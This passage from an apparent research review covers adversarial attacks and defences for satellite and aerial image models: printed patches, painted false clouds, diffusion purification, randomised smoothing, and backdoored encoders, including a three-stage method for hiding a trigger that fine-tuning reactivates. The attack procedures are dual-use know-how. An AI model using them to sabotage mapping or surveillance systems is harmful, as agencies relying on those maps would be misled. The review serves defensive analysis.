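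*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) repeats the Du team's figures, with credit, in its table of physical results, so it is not a second field test. Its digital results are new and support the same point about random patterns. Pasting a random sheet on each roof lowered the detector's average precision, which reflects both misses and false alarms, from 56% to 20%. An optimised sheet lowered it to 6%.

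### A field test in which nothing worked

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) got the opposite result in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. The team, mostly from the RAND Corporation, fixed printed patches 1.2 metres square to the roof of a Jeep and laid others along its route through the Californian desert. A drone followed and filmed the Jeep, mostly from about 120 metres. The team ran four versions of a detector on the footage and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

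The patches did work when the team pasted them digitally into images, including images of the same desert. When shown close-range phone photographs of the printed sheets, the detector also reported many objects that weren't there.

Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the main problem. One patch, 160 pixels wide, was trained on xView, a set of 30 cm satellite images that US defence and intelligence bodies assembled for national security and disaster response. At that resolution the patch represents a square 48 metres wide, but the printed one was 1.2 metres wide, 40 times too small. In a digital check, shrinking a patch by only a tenth removed its effect.

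Hartnett and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples pose no serious threat to overhead detectors, at least with the models and methods of the time. That conclusion is too strong, because they designed nearly all their patches without random changes of size, a standard technique for making a pattern work at different distances. The Du team, by contrast, scaled its patterns to the size of the printed sheet in the scene. The two results are consistent if a patch works only near the distance and in the kind of place its maker prepared for. Hartnett and colleagues also attacked rather weak detectors, which may be easier to fool, but whose frequent errors on clean images also make a patch's effect harder to see.

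### What distance does to a patch

Shrestha and colleagues used a simulated city to vary distance while holding everything else constant. They used a decal 2 metres wide, limited to colours their printer could reproduce, and counted how often SegFormer-B0 missed a vehicle it had detected without the decal. From nearly overhead, it missed the vehicle 69% of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres, 18% at 30 to 40 metres, 7% at 40 to 50 metres and 4% above 50 metres.

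Based on the camera's geometry, each pixel covered roughly 3 to 4 centimetres of ground in the lowest height band and 7 to 9 in the highest. The attack had almost stopped working in the highest band, even though the pixels there were still only a third of the size of those in a good commercial satellite image. The decal was more than 20 pixels across at the greatest height, but it would be fewer than seven across in a 30 cm satellite image. A patch designed for satellites could use larger blocks of colour, but it would soon be larger than the car.

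Averaged over all heights, the rate also fell with angle, from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The time of day made less difference, with rates between 11% and 17%.

The results also depended heavily on the target model. The same decal caused six segmentation models to miss between 2% and 77% of the vehicles. Against four object detectors, which are more commonly used to find vehicles, it worked 3% to 5% of the time, while a decal of the same size with no attack in it worked 1% to 5% of the time. A study that leaves out this comparison will attribute losses to its patch that any covering, such as a tarpaulin, would have caused.

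As a physical check, the team put printed decals on two die-cast model cars. A scale model is a fair substitute in terms of pixel count, because an object a tenth of the size fills the same number of pixels at a tenth of the distance. *Dual ensemble enhanced physical attacks on aerial detection* (2025) also used scaled set-ups. But images of a model car indoors lack the atmospheric effects found in aerial images, and the model's paint and lighting differ from those of a real car outdoors.

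The attack succeeded in none of the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights. The simulation had predicted a 12.1% success rate, and this result does not rule that out, because even a patch that works 13.3% of the time would fail 21 times in a row in one experiment out of twenty. Shrestha and colleagues say their test was too small to tell a weak attack from a useless one.

### Painting a false cloud

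A cloud detector is an attractive target because a false cloud can remove a whole scene. Some satellites run the detector on board and transmit only the clear images to save bandwidth. The European Space Agency's PhiSat-1 carried such a detector, called CloudScout. If the detector mistakes clear ground for cloud, the satellite never transmits the image, so nobody can check it. A missing image would not seem odd, since cloud covers about two thirds of the Earth at any time.

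Du, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, rebuilt the cloud detector CloudScout from its published description and attacked their copy. They measured how 80 exterior paints reflect light across Sentinel-2's 13 bands and limited the attack pattern to mixtures of those paints. The finished pattern was 100 by 100 pixels. At 20 metres per pixel, it would cover a square 2 kilometres wide, or 4 square kilometres of a scene of about 105 square kilometres.

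CloudScout correctly classified all 400 test scenes as clear without the pattern, but only 19% of them with it. The detector uses just three bands, two of which lie outside the red, green and blue that people see, so the team could also disguise the pattern. With a version coloured to look like desert to people, the detector still classified only 37% of the scenes correctly.

The team tested the patterns only on a computer. It did not paint them on the ground and had no satellite to photograph them. Some airports and solar farms are larger than 4 square kilometres, as the team points out, but an airport is hard to build in secret. Smaller patterns were much less effective. With four or six squares, each a kilometre wide, the detector was right on 62% to 87% of the scenes.

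When the team gave the detector all 13 bands and designed a new pattern against it, the detector was still right on 96% of the scenes. Unlike someone editing an image file, a painter can't set each band separately, and it seems no mixture of the 80 paints looked enough like cloud in all 13 bands at once.

The danger is also smaller when the cloud detector runs on the ground. An office that skips the pixels its software marks as cloud will miss whatever they show, but it still has the image and can turn to radar.

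### Changing only the later picture

A ground attacker faces another restriction when a model compares images from two dates. The earlier image is usually in the archive already, so the attacker can change only the later one. Yu and colleagues describe recent work on building change detection that uses physical-style patches to alter the scene after the event, and report that this was enough to spoil the map of which buildings had changed. That work covers only buildings, and only whether they changed. When Yu and colleagues tested changes to a single date themselves, they edited the image files, so nothing had to be printed or photographed.

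### Tyres on bombers and paint on warships

Commercial satellite images from 2023 showed Russian Tu-95 bombers at Engels air base with car tyres laid over their wings and bodies. A NATO official told CNN at the time that the tyres were probably there to protect the aircraft from drones. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, instead used the tyres as an example of how a simple change can stop a computer-vision model from recognising an aircraft.

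The images show the tyres, but both explanations are outsiders' interpretations of Russian intentions. Moore's remark is the better evidence that someone meant to mislead a model, though no published test accompanied it. If that was the purpose, the model was most likely one that guides a drone or missile during its final approach, when a tyre covers many pixels. In a satellite image with 30 cm pixels, a tyre is about two pixels wide, while the aircraft's wings span more than 160 pixels. Analysts looking at the satellite images easily recognised the bombers under the tyres.

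The evidence suggests that paint on and around ships is meant to deceive people. In 2023 the Russian frigate Admiral Essen had its bow and stern painted black, which makes the grey part in the middle look like a shorter ship. Navies used similar paint in both world wars to confuse people looking through periscopes. Britain's Ministry of Defence has also reported ship silhouettes painted on Russian quays, and judged that they were probably meant to confuse drone operators. A painted outline might mislead an optical model too, but no published test shows this. Neither trick would do much against radar, because radar doesn't detect colour and a painted silhouette contains no steel.

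## Methods that make models harder to fool

An agency can try to make its model less sensitive to changes in a scene or an image, since it can't stop a stranger from painting a quay and may not control every computer an image passes through. Some defences change the model's weights through extra training, while others alter only the image before it reaches the encoder. Researchers have tested these defences mostly on small pixel changes and much less on patches or paint.

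### An attacker who knows about the defence

The easiest defence is to compress every image as a JPEG before the model processes it. Compression removes fine detail, and adversarial changes are mostly fine detail. But an attacker who knows about the compression can search for changes that survive it.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two filters, JPEG compression and random noise, against attacks on images of pages given to AI agents. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker was unaware of the filter and 8.3% when the attacker had planned for it. With random noise, it was 39.6% and 12.1%. The filters also lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by about 3 points.

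In a test that researchers call an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and tries to get around it. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether a defence has removed a weakness or only made it harder to find with one particular attack. Keeping the defence secret is a poor substitute for testing it, because contractors and former staff may know about it.

Defences against adversarial patches can also fail when attackers adapt to them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed one defence, SAC, while another, PAD, held up. It attributes PAD's success to the large segmentation model it contains, which makes it hard for attackers to compute useful gradients. This is only moderately reassuring, because attackers might find a better way to compute them. Among aerial studies, *ARMOR* (2026), a defence for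 detecting cars from a fixed overhead camera, sets the right standard because it assumes an attacker who knows the hardened detector's weights and designs the roof patch against them.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts attacked images into the training process. In the notation used for the attacks, with θ for the model's weights, the aim is:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

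For each batch of images, adversarial training attacks the current model, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. With a five-step projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, each update takes six gradient computations instead of one. At that rate, training the larger version of Prithvi would take about 350,000 processor hours instead of 58,000.

The defence sits in the weights, so an ordinary white-box attack on the finished model is already an attack by someone who knows the defence. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, ran such attacks on models for hyperspectral images, which record hundreds of narrow bands. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of four scenes with a budget of 8/255. Under AutoAttack, accuracy fell from 97% to 73% on the Pavia scene and from 88% to 78% on Washington, but from 93% to 28%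 on Houston. (On the fourth scene, Salinas, AutoAttack needed more memory than they had.)

The Houston model's measured robustness also depended heavily on the choice of attack. It was 84% accurate under an attack called CW, 34% under fifty steps of PGD and 28% under AutoAttack, so testing it only with CW would have greatly overstated its robustness.

Training that used less computation gave weaker protection. When the software used a single-step attack during training, accuracy under AutoAttack was 58% on Pavia and 14% on Houston. RSAT, a variant that other researchers had developed for optical and radar images, was 96% accurate on unaltered Houston images but less than 4% accurate under AutoAttack.

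Zhang and colleagues trained six other networks with and without attacked images, and accuracy on unaltered images differed by at most 1.7 points in either direction. Adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD by 1 to 20 points. Those gains are hard to interpret because some of the networks were over 80% accurate under PGD without adversarial training. In tests by Mei and colleagues, AutoAttack reduced every ordinary classifier's accuracy to almost zero, so this PGD attack may not have been at full strength.

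Adversarial training also changed which mistakes the models made. On Pavia, the models mislabeled many classes as "meadows", and bare soil accounted for a disproportionate share of these errors. An insurer using such a model could mistake a failed field for a growing one. The pattern did not appear on two optical datasets. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by giving more weight in the loss to rare classes and to classes with similar spectra. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 78% to 90% on Washington, but only from 28% to 32% on Houston.

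### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

Purification tries to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches the model, so it also works in front of a frozen encoder. The three researchers who later attacked change-detection models had earlier built such a defence, called UAD-RS. Yu, Ghamisi and Xu (2023), in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models*, first trained a diffusion model on clean images. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. To purify an image x, the software mixes it with noise:

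noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

Each noising step reduces the share of the attacked image that remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, ideally taking the attacker's changes with it. The changes survive if there is too little noise, but too much destroys the scene. UAD-RS therefore tries twelve settings, from 10 to 120 steps, on 100 attacked images and keeps the one whose purified images produce encoder outputs most like those of clean images.

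On the AID scenes, the CW attack reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 96% on clean images to 0%, and purification restored it to 57%. Accuracy after purification was only about 35% on Xu and Ghamisi's ready-made transfer images, even though that attack requires less knowledge of the model. Those images contain features blended from real scenes, which may be harder for a denoiser to remove because they look less like noise.

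The diffusion model must also be trained on images similar to those it will purify. When Yu and colleagues trained it on UCM and used it to purify AID images, accuracy was 3 to 21 points lower than with a diffusion model trained on AID. An agency would need a diffusion model trained for its own sensor and region. Very bright pixels, such as those in the Zurich images, caused uneven purification. Purification is also slow, because the denoising network has to run up to 120 times per image.

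The paper reports accuracy on clean images only without the purifier, so it is unknown how much purifying them lowers accuracy. Work on general images suggests the drop can be large. In *Divide and Conquer* (2025), raising a purifier's noise setting from 0.3 to 0.4 lowered accuracy on clean images from 73% to 62%, and accuracy under attack also fell. The drop could be larger in damage mapping, since a denoiser trained on ordinary scenes might smooth away a collapsed roof.

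The main weakness of the UAD-RS evidence is that the attacks targeted the classifier without accounting for the purifier. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a proper test. A first attack on a diffusion purifier for general images replaced the purifier with a simpler network when computing gradients, and accuracy stayed at 69%. A second attack computed the gradient through the whole purifier and succeeded, using two A100 graphics processors for two days. Most research teams and any state attacker could afford that.

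### Defences against false clouds

An attacker can also disguise the changes as weather. Sun, Fu and colleagues, in *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection*, built a digital cloud from two adjustable layers, a cloud mask and an exposure map:

cloudy image = image × exposure × (1 − mask) + mask

The attack tunes both layers to mislead a detector that outlines prominent objects such as ships and oil tanks. A second network rejects clouds that look unnatural. The detector's F-measure, a variant of the F-score, was 0.90 on clear images, 0.83 under ordinary simulated clouds and 0.26 under adversarial clouds.

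Their defence, DefenseNet, is a network that learns to remove such clouds before detection. It restored the F-measure to 0.82. It did less well against attacks it had not been trained on, and under one of them the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.33. A version built on an existing haze-removal network reached 0.53 against the same attack. DefenseNet also lowered the score under ordinary clouds from 0.83 to 0.77, while the haze-removal version left it at 0.83.

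Sun and colleagues describe DefenseNet as a white-box defence, but their attacker knows only the detector's internals and computes nothing through DefenseNet. The results therefore don't show how it would fare against an attacker who planned for it. Simple filters aren't dependable either. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes fog-like patterns that remained effective after JPEG compression and filtering.

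### Training for consistent answers

Real haze or a carelessly worded question can also make a vision-language model fail. In *RemoteShield*, Min, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give the same answer despite both. They started with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open general-purpose model, and about 20,000 satellite-image tasks. Each task had four versions: the original, one with simulated cloud and fog, one with a reworded question, and one with both.

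The model answered every version several times, and software scored each answer against the correct one. The team then trained the model on the original and the doubly disturbed versions using preference training, which raises the probability of the best answer relative to the worst. Training took eight passes through the data on six graphics processors.

| Task | Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, disturbed |
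|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.4% | 58.3% |
| Answering questions | RemoteShield | 89.5% | 86.7% |
| Locating a described object | Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.0% | 49.4% |
| Locating a described object | RemoteShield | 68.5% | 64.4% |

Accuracy on undisturbed examples rose, partly because the training covered the same kinds of task as the test. On the location task, ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of original and disturbed examples did worse than no fine-tuning, so comparing good and bad answers seems to matter.

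RemoteShield's training improved accuracy more clearly than robustness. When Min and colleagues increased the simulated fog from light to heavy, the starting model's accuracy at locating objects fell from 53.9% to 35.7%, and RemoteShield's fell from 68.9% to 50.6%, a drop of about 18 points for both. The training mostly raised accuracy at every fog level, although RemoteShield's answers also stayed somewhat more consistent. They did not test optimised attacks, so RemoteShield's resistance to an attacker is unknown.

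### A guarantee within a radius

Every result so far depends on the attacks that someone tried. Randomised smoothing instead gives a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image, classify the noisy copy, repeat this many times and return the most frequent label. If that label comes up with probability p, no change to the image shorter than R can alter the answer:

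R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

R is the certified radius, a Euclidean distance, so the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, gives the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the distribution lies. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33.

Among all classifiers that return the label with probability p, the easiest to fool has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of length d lowers this classifier's probability of returning the label to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. Every other classifier does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for every network and every attacker, including one who knows about the smoothing.

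With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. A three-band tile of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, gives a change of length √150,528 / 255, or 1.52. The guarantee therefore covers a one-step change to about 22,000 of the values, but not to all of them.

In the simple flood model from the section on pixel changes, a village with a score of 2.0 lies 1.29 from the boundary between "flooded" and "dry" if the model's weights are all the same size. The attacker's one-level change flipped the answer because its length, 1.52, is greater than that distance.

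More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. The next table uses results from Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, a dataset of everyday photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly and whose label provably stays the same within the radius.

| Noise σ | Radius | Same length spread evenly over the tile | Certified accuracy | Accuracy with no attack |
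|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 brightness levels | 49% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.7 levels | 37% | 57% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.3 levels | 19% | 57% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 2.0 levels | 12% | 44% |

The two-level budget in the change-detection attacks has a length of 3.04, just beyond the last row of the table. Patches are far beyond it. A patch 30 pixels wide that shifts each of its values by half the brightness range has a length of about 26.

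The method also needs many model runs, because software can only estimate p by counting. To be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99, the software has to run the model on at least 688 noisy copies of a tile and get the same label every time. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) extends the method to label every pixel, as a flood map requires.

A certificate can also be wrong because of how software rounds numbers. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) exploited this rounding to build a classifier that was certified against changes up to a distance of 3 on 1,000 test images, even though each image had a successful attack within a distance of 1. The paper also gives a fix that adds almost no computing time for images. Even a sound certificate shows only that the label is stable, not that it is correct.

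### Comparing sensors and dates

A model with two sources of information may not detect that one has been altered. In the change-detection attacks, altering only one of the two images still cut the score by 53% to 73%. *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2020), by a different group, found a similar weakness in a model that combines colour and thermal images, where attacking one sensor was enough to mislead the model. Ordinary training does not teach a model to detect conflicts between its sources, because all the sources it trains on are genuine.

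*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) describes an extra network that learns to pick out the source that is inconsistent with the others. The model then uses only the consistent sources. This needs at least three sources to work well, because a conflict between two shows that something is wrong but not which source to discard.

An agency can map the same area from separate data sources and compare the results. A flood office, for example, could use one model on Sentinel-2's optical images and another on Sentinel-1's radar. Someone editing the files would have to alter both sets so that the maps still agreed. Comparing dates would help against a false cloud painted on the ground, which would still be in the same place on the satellite's next pass.

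Comparing two maps takes staff time because someone has to check by hand each village where they disagree. If each map is right about 90% of villages and their errors are unrelated, the maps will disagree on 18 villages in 100 even without an attacker. In one village in 100, both maps will be wrong in the same way, and the comparison will miss the error. That number rises if the errors are related, as they may be when both maps share an encoder.

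### Do the makers of foundation models test for attacks?

Developers of geospatial foundation models have published almost no attack tests. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues searched 152 papers that present such models. They found only one that reports a classic robustness check, which tested HyperSIGMA against FGSM and PGD attacks, JPEG compression and random noise. The few other papers that examine robustness mostly test whether a model still works in a new region or with a new sensor. Some developers may run private tests, but agencies can't weigh those results unless they see them.

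An agency that downloads an encoder such as Prithvi can run the missing test itself by computing a PGD attack through the encoder and the agency's own head. Users of AlphaEarth's published embeddings can't run this test, and they can't purify or smooth the images either, because they don't process the images themselves.

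## Poisoned training data and backdoored pretrained models

Almost every undefended model fails a PGD test, so an agency cannot use the test to tell whether someone has also planted a weakness in its model. An attacker has to plant one before the model is finished, either by changing the images and labels it learns from or by tampering with the pretrained encoder before the agency downloads it.

### False labels

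A labelled training set pairs each image with a label. The poisoning rate is the share of these pairs that the attacker has changed. If a flood office trains a head on 600 labelled tiles and a contractor has falsified 30 of them, the poisoning rate is 5%.

If the 30 tiles all show flooded orchards that the contractor labelled as dry, the head will tend to miss water under trees. An accuracy test can reveal this if the test labels come from a different source. But developers often shuffle one collection and set part of it aside for testing. About 5% of the test labels are then false too, and the test counts the model's mistakes on flooded orchards as correct. Sometimes the people who report the labels also benefit from them, as when farmers declare the crops they are paid for.

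### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

A backdoor causes no errors until the attacker wants them. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small white square, to some of the training images and gives those images false labels. The other images and labels stay correct. Training then lowers the sum of two errors:

error on ordinary images + λ × failure to give the false label when the trigger is present

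The number λ sets how much the backdoor counts. A large network can usually satisfy both demands, because they never concern the same image.

Suppose poisoned training has turned one of the water-or-dry head's 64 input numbers into a trigger detector, which is 0 for ordinary tiles and 1 when the square is present. If that number has a weight of −20, a flooded tile that scores 2.0 without the square scores −18 with it. On 10,000 ordinary test tiles, this model gives the same answers as a clean one. A random ground sample also misses the backdoor, because almost no place in it would contain the trigger.

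### The first satellite backdoors

Ethan Brewer, Jason Lin and Dan Runfola were the first to plant a backdoor in a satellite image classifier, in *Susceptibility & defense of satellite image-trained convolutional networks to backdoor attacks* (2022). The work is part of geoLab's *Satellite Data Poisoning Project (SDPP)*, which started at William & Mary in 2019. According to Xu and colleagues, Brewer's team pasted a white square of 25 by 25 pixels into some training images, gave those images false labels, and trained a standard VGG-16 network on the mixture. They used the UC Merced land-use images (UCM) and a set of road images labelled by quality. A UCM pixel covers 30 centimetres, so the square would be 7.5 metres wide on the ground, about the size of a small house.

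The backdoor's success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending mostly on which classes the attacker chose and on features that are common in satellite images. This may be partly because many satellite scenes contain bright rectangles such as roofs. A network can't easily learn that a white square means "golf course" if white squares are also common in many other classes.

Brewer's team also tried to detect the poisoned images by activation clustering. For each class, this method reduces the activations in the network's last layers to three numbers per image, then sorts the images into two groups. If the class contains poisoned images, they should form their own group. Xu and colleagues present such grouping as a useful clue, but Brewer's team concluded that existing defences were generally ineffective on satellite data. The method also needs the training images, which an agency that downloads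 a finished model doesn't have.

Other researchers later planted a similar trigger in every band of a remote-sensing dataset, and eight standard methods for detecting or repairing backdoors had difficulty with it. None of them could stop a version that put the trigger in only some of the bands. An analyst who looks only at the red, green and blue bands could miss such a trigger.

### Hiding the trigger in the coarse part of an image

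A white square is easy to see, so Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, looked for a less obvious trigger. A wavelet transform splits an image into a coarse version, which holds the broad areas of brightness and colour, and the fine details, such as edges. Their attack mixes a second image, the trigger, into the coarse version only:

new coarse version = 0.6 × coarse version of the image + 0.4 × coarse version of the trigger

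The software then restores the original image's details. Both triggers came from Xu and Ghamisi's transfer attack. One was the blurred average of ten scenes, and the other was made of strips cut from ten scenes.

Dräger and colleagues poisoned 30% of the training images and relabelled each as the next class in the list, so a golf course, for example, became a harbour. They also tested Brewer's white square the same way. The table shows the results for ResNet-18, with the strips as the wavelet trigger. The attack success rate counts every misclassified image, as Xu and Ghamisi's did.

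| Test images | Trigger | Accuracy on clean images, untouched model | Accuracy on clean images, backdoored model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM | White square | 95.7% | 83.7% | 45.1% |
| UCM | Wavelet | 95.7% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| AID | White square | 94.7% | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| AID | Wavelet | 94.7% | 93.6% | 97.6% |

The white square lowered accuracy on clean UCM images by 12 points, which a careful tester would notice, while the wavelet trigger lowered it by 2 points, which could easily be mistaken for chance. On AID, which has almost five times as many training images, the two triggers were about equally effective.

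The difference was larger for models that label every pixel. With the blurred average as the trigger, four such networks mislabelled 85% to 90% of the pixels in triggered images of Vaihingen and Zurich, while their F-scores on clean images fell by 1 to 7 points. With the white square, they mislabelled 9% to 42%. The lower end of that range may just be the networks' ordinary error rate, since the measure counts every wrong pixel.

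Dräger and colleagues call their attack invisible. But in a later review, Xu and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, wrote that no backdoor pattern for satellite images was yet imperceptible to people, because the existing ones were either visible squares or changed the image's visual style.

A poisoning rate of 30% is also very high. Every poisoned image has a false label, so a person checking the labels can spot them without noticing the trigger. At this rate, a random sample of 20 images would include at least one poisoned image about 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.7^20). At a poisoning rate of 1%, it would include one only 18% of the time. The results at 30% therefore show that these networks can learn a hidden trigger, but not that an outsider could get enough mislabeled images into an agency's data.

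Both experiments used edited image files. A trigger laid on the ground would be more dangerous, since the attacker would need no access to the images after training. Researchers have used a physical sticker to make a backdoored model read a stop sign as a 100 km/h speed limit. Xu and colleagues described physical backdoors for satellite images as an open question. The results on printed patches suggest that pixel size would again be the main obstacle. However, an attacker who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that is easy to photograph, such as a large plain square.

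### One encoder, many agencies

Poisoned labels usually harm one or a few models, but a tampered pretrained encoder can affect every agency that downloads it, and the attacker doesn't need access to the agencies' data.

Security research on geospatial AI was slow to address poisoning and backdoors. *Building Privacy-Preserving and Secure Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Foundation Models (Vision Paper)* (Rao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) lists the risks at each stage of a geospatial foundation model's life cycle. They include poisoned instructions in fine-tuning data, and misleading user feedback that could teach a model false geography or make it produce controversial geopolitical statements. Most of the list concerns privacy, though, and it omits encoders that already contain a backdoor when users download them.

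Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, describe how such an encoder works, using everyday images. The attacker starts with an honest encoder f and trains a copy f′ with two main aims. For ordinary images, f′ should produce nearly the same embedding as f. For images with the trigger, it should produce an embedding close to those of typical images from a class the attacker has chosen. In symbols, the training raises

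similarity( f′(image + trigger), typical embedding of the chosen class ) + λ × similarity( f′(clean image), f(clean image) )

The agency then unknowingly completes the attack by training its classification head. If the chosen class is "parking lot", the head learns from correct labels to associate embeddings in that region with parking lots. When the trigger later moves the embedding of a military airfield image into the same region, the head classifies the airfield as a parking lot. The agency's training data does not need to contain any triggered images.

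Wang and colleagues say their attack applies only when customers take an encoder from an untrusted source. How narrow this condition is depends on how agencies decide which sources to trust.

Until recently, agencies had some protection if they fine-tuned the encoder (continued training its weights on their own labelled images), because fine-tuning on clean images tends to overwrite a backdoor. An older attack called Latent Backdoor worked 99% of the time when part of the encoder stayed frozen, but never when the victim retrained all of it.

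### A backdoor that fine-tuning switches on

In November 2026 a team mostly from MIT published *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026), which describes an attack that survives fine-tuning and even depends on it. The attacker starts with an ordinary pretrained encoder and a modest set of labelled images for the kind of task they expect the victim to have. The attack then has three stages.

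1. **Choosing the trigger.** The attacker fine-tunes ten copies of the encoder to imitate what the victim might do. Software then searches for a faint pattern, limited to 8/255 per value, that the original encoder ignores but that makes the fine-tuned copies give the chosen answer.
2. **Planting the backdoor.** The attacker trains the encoder on the expected task, with the trigger and the false label on 5% of the images. Two further terms in the loss keep the encoder's outputs and weights close to those of the original.
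3. **Hiding it.** The attacker trains the encoder a little more, penalising it whenever the chosen answer comes out on top for a triggered image. The penalty stops only when some other answer is ahead by a fixed margin.

The attacker publishes the result as a normal pretrained encoder. A victim who fine-tunes it on clean images brings the backdoor back.

In one test, the attacker and the victim used separate images from RESISC, a public set of aerial and satellite scenes in 45 classes. A ResNet-50 encoder gave the attacker's chosen answer for 0.01% of images containing the trigger before fine-tuning and for 87% afterwards, while its accuracy on clean images reached 93%. Jin and colleagues don't fully explain why fine-tuning reactivates the backdoor, and they say their mathematical analysis doesn't establish the mechanism. Their experiments suggest that the backdoor survives because the encoder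 learns it together with the real task, so that both rely on the same features.

In the harder satellite test, the attacker prepared the encoder with images from one dataset, RESISC, and the victim fine-tuned it on another, UCM. The chosen answer was "parking lot", a class in both datasets.

| Encoder | Accuracy on clean UCM images | Triggered images labelled "parking lot" | Eligible images that flipped to "parking lot" |
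|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89% | 94% | 87% |
| CLIP | 92% | 61% | 49% |
| DINOv2 | 91% | 56% | 40% |

The last two columns differ because papers define attack success differently. The usual attack success rate includes images that really do show parking lots. The last column includes only images that show something else, and counts an attack as successful only if the trigger changes the model's answer from another class to "parking lot". The two rates can differ greatly when there are few classes. On a medical dataset with two classes, one of the older attacks scored 57% on the usual measure and 2% on the stricter one.

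The CLIP result is the least certain, with a margin of 17 points either way over five runs. DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder from Meta, was trained on unlabeled images, as were Prithvi and many other geospatial encoders. So 40% may be a better guess for those encoders than 87%, but nobody has run this attack on a geospatial foundation model.

### What the attacker has to get right

Poison-then-Hide works only if the attacker correctly guesses the victim's task and a class the victim will use. This isn't very hard when the victim is a public body, because public bodies often publish what they map and which classes they use.

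The victim's images must also look fairly similar to the attacker's. When the attacker backdoored an encoder using photographs of house numbers and the victim fine-tuned it on handwritten digits, the share of images whose classification flipped fell from 45% to 0.04%, although the ten classes were the same. An attacker who backdoors an encoder using 30-centimetre aerial photographs would therefore probably fail against an agency that fine-tunes it on 10-metre Sentinel-2 images. This is an inference from the digit experiment, and a team would have to test it.

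The backdoor may also disappear by accident if the victim's training data contain the images that the attacker poisoned, but with correct labels, because fine-tuning then corrects them one by one. In a test with 919 poisoned images, the attack failed completely when the victim had all of them, and the strict success rate was 6% when the victim had three quarters. With a quarter or a half, the attack worked in some runs and not in others. There are few public satellite datasets, so an attacker who relies on one takes a real risk that the victim uses it too.

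An attacker needs little computing power, since the whole procedure took between 30 minutes and 6 hours on one graphics processor. Having more data doesn't protect the victim much. In the house-number test, the attack still worked 55% of the time when the victim had about 200 times as many images as the attacker.

The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, so an attacker can't paint it on a roof and needs access to the image file. Someone with that access can often do a lot of damage without a backdoor. Bai et al. did so with patterns computed from an unmodified public encoder, although those patterns were twice as strong as the trigger and the attacker couldn't choose which wrong answer the model gave. A backdoor allows that choice, which matters to someone who wants an airfield labeled as a parking lot rather than misclassified at random.

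### Looking for the backdoor

Jin and colleagues tested seven defences against their own attack. The results below are for the ResNet-50 model on the RESISC dataset, except for CLIP-Inspector, which works only on CLIP. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 87% and accuracy was 93%.

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a small pattern that sends every image to one class | Flagged one of five fine-tuned models, for the wrong classes, and none of five hidden ones |
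| DECREE | Searches for a small pattern that gives all images nearly the same embedding | Flagged none of the ten |
| Fine-Pruning | Switches off the parts of the network that respond least to clean images | Success fell to 20% and accuracy to 62%; more clean training brought them back to 48% and 92% |
| MIMIC | Retrains the encoder to match a clean reference encoder | Success fell below 4%, then rose to between 7% and 47% after fine-tuning |
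| MARTINI | Reconstructs the trigger and retrains the model with correct labels | Success was still 82% after fine-tuning |
| DeDe | Rebuilds each image from its embedding and rejects images that come out badly | Rejected 79% of clean images, and the attack worked on 96% of the triggered images it accepted |
| CLIP-Inspector | Reconstructs the trigger in a CLIP model and uses it to repair the model | Flagged all five models; success fell to 2% with accuracy at 95% |

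Neural Cleanse and DECREE search for unusually small triggers, so they may miss a faint pattern that covers the whole image. MIMIC performed best with a reference encoder known to be clean, but an agency that has such an encoder could use it instead of the suspect one.

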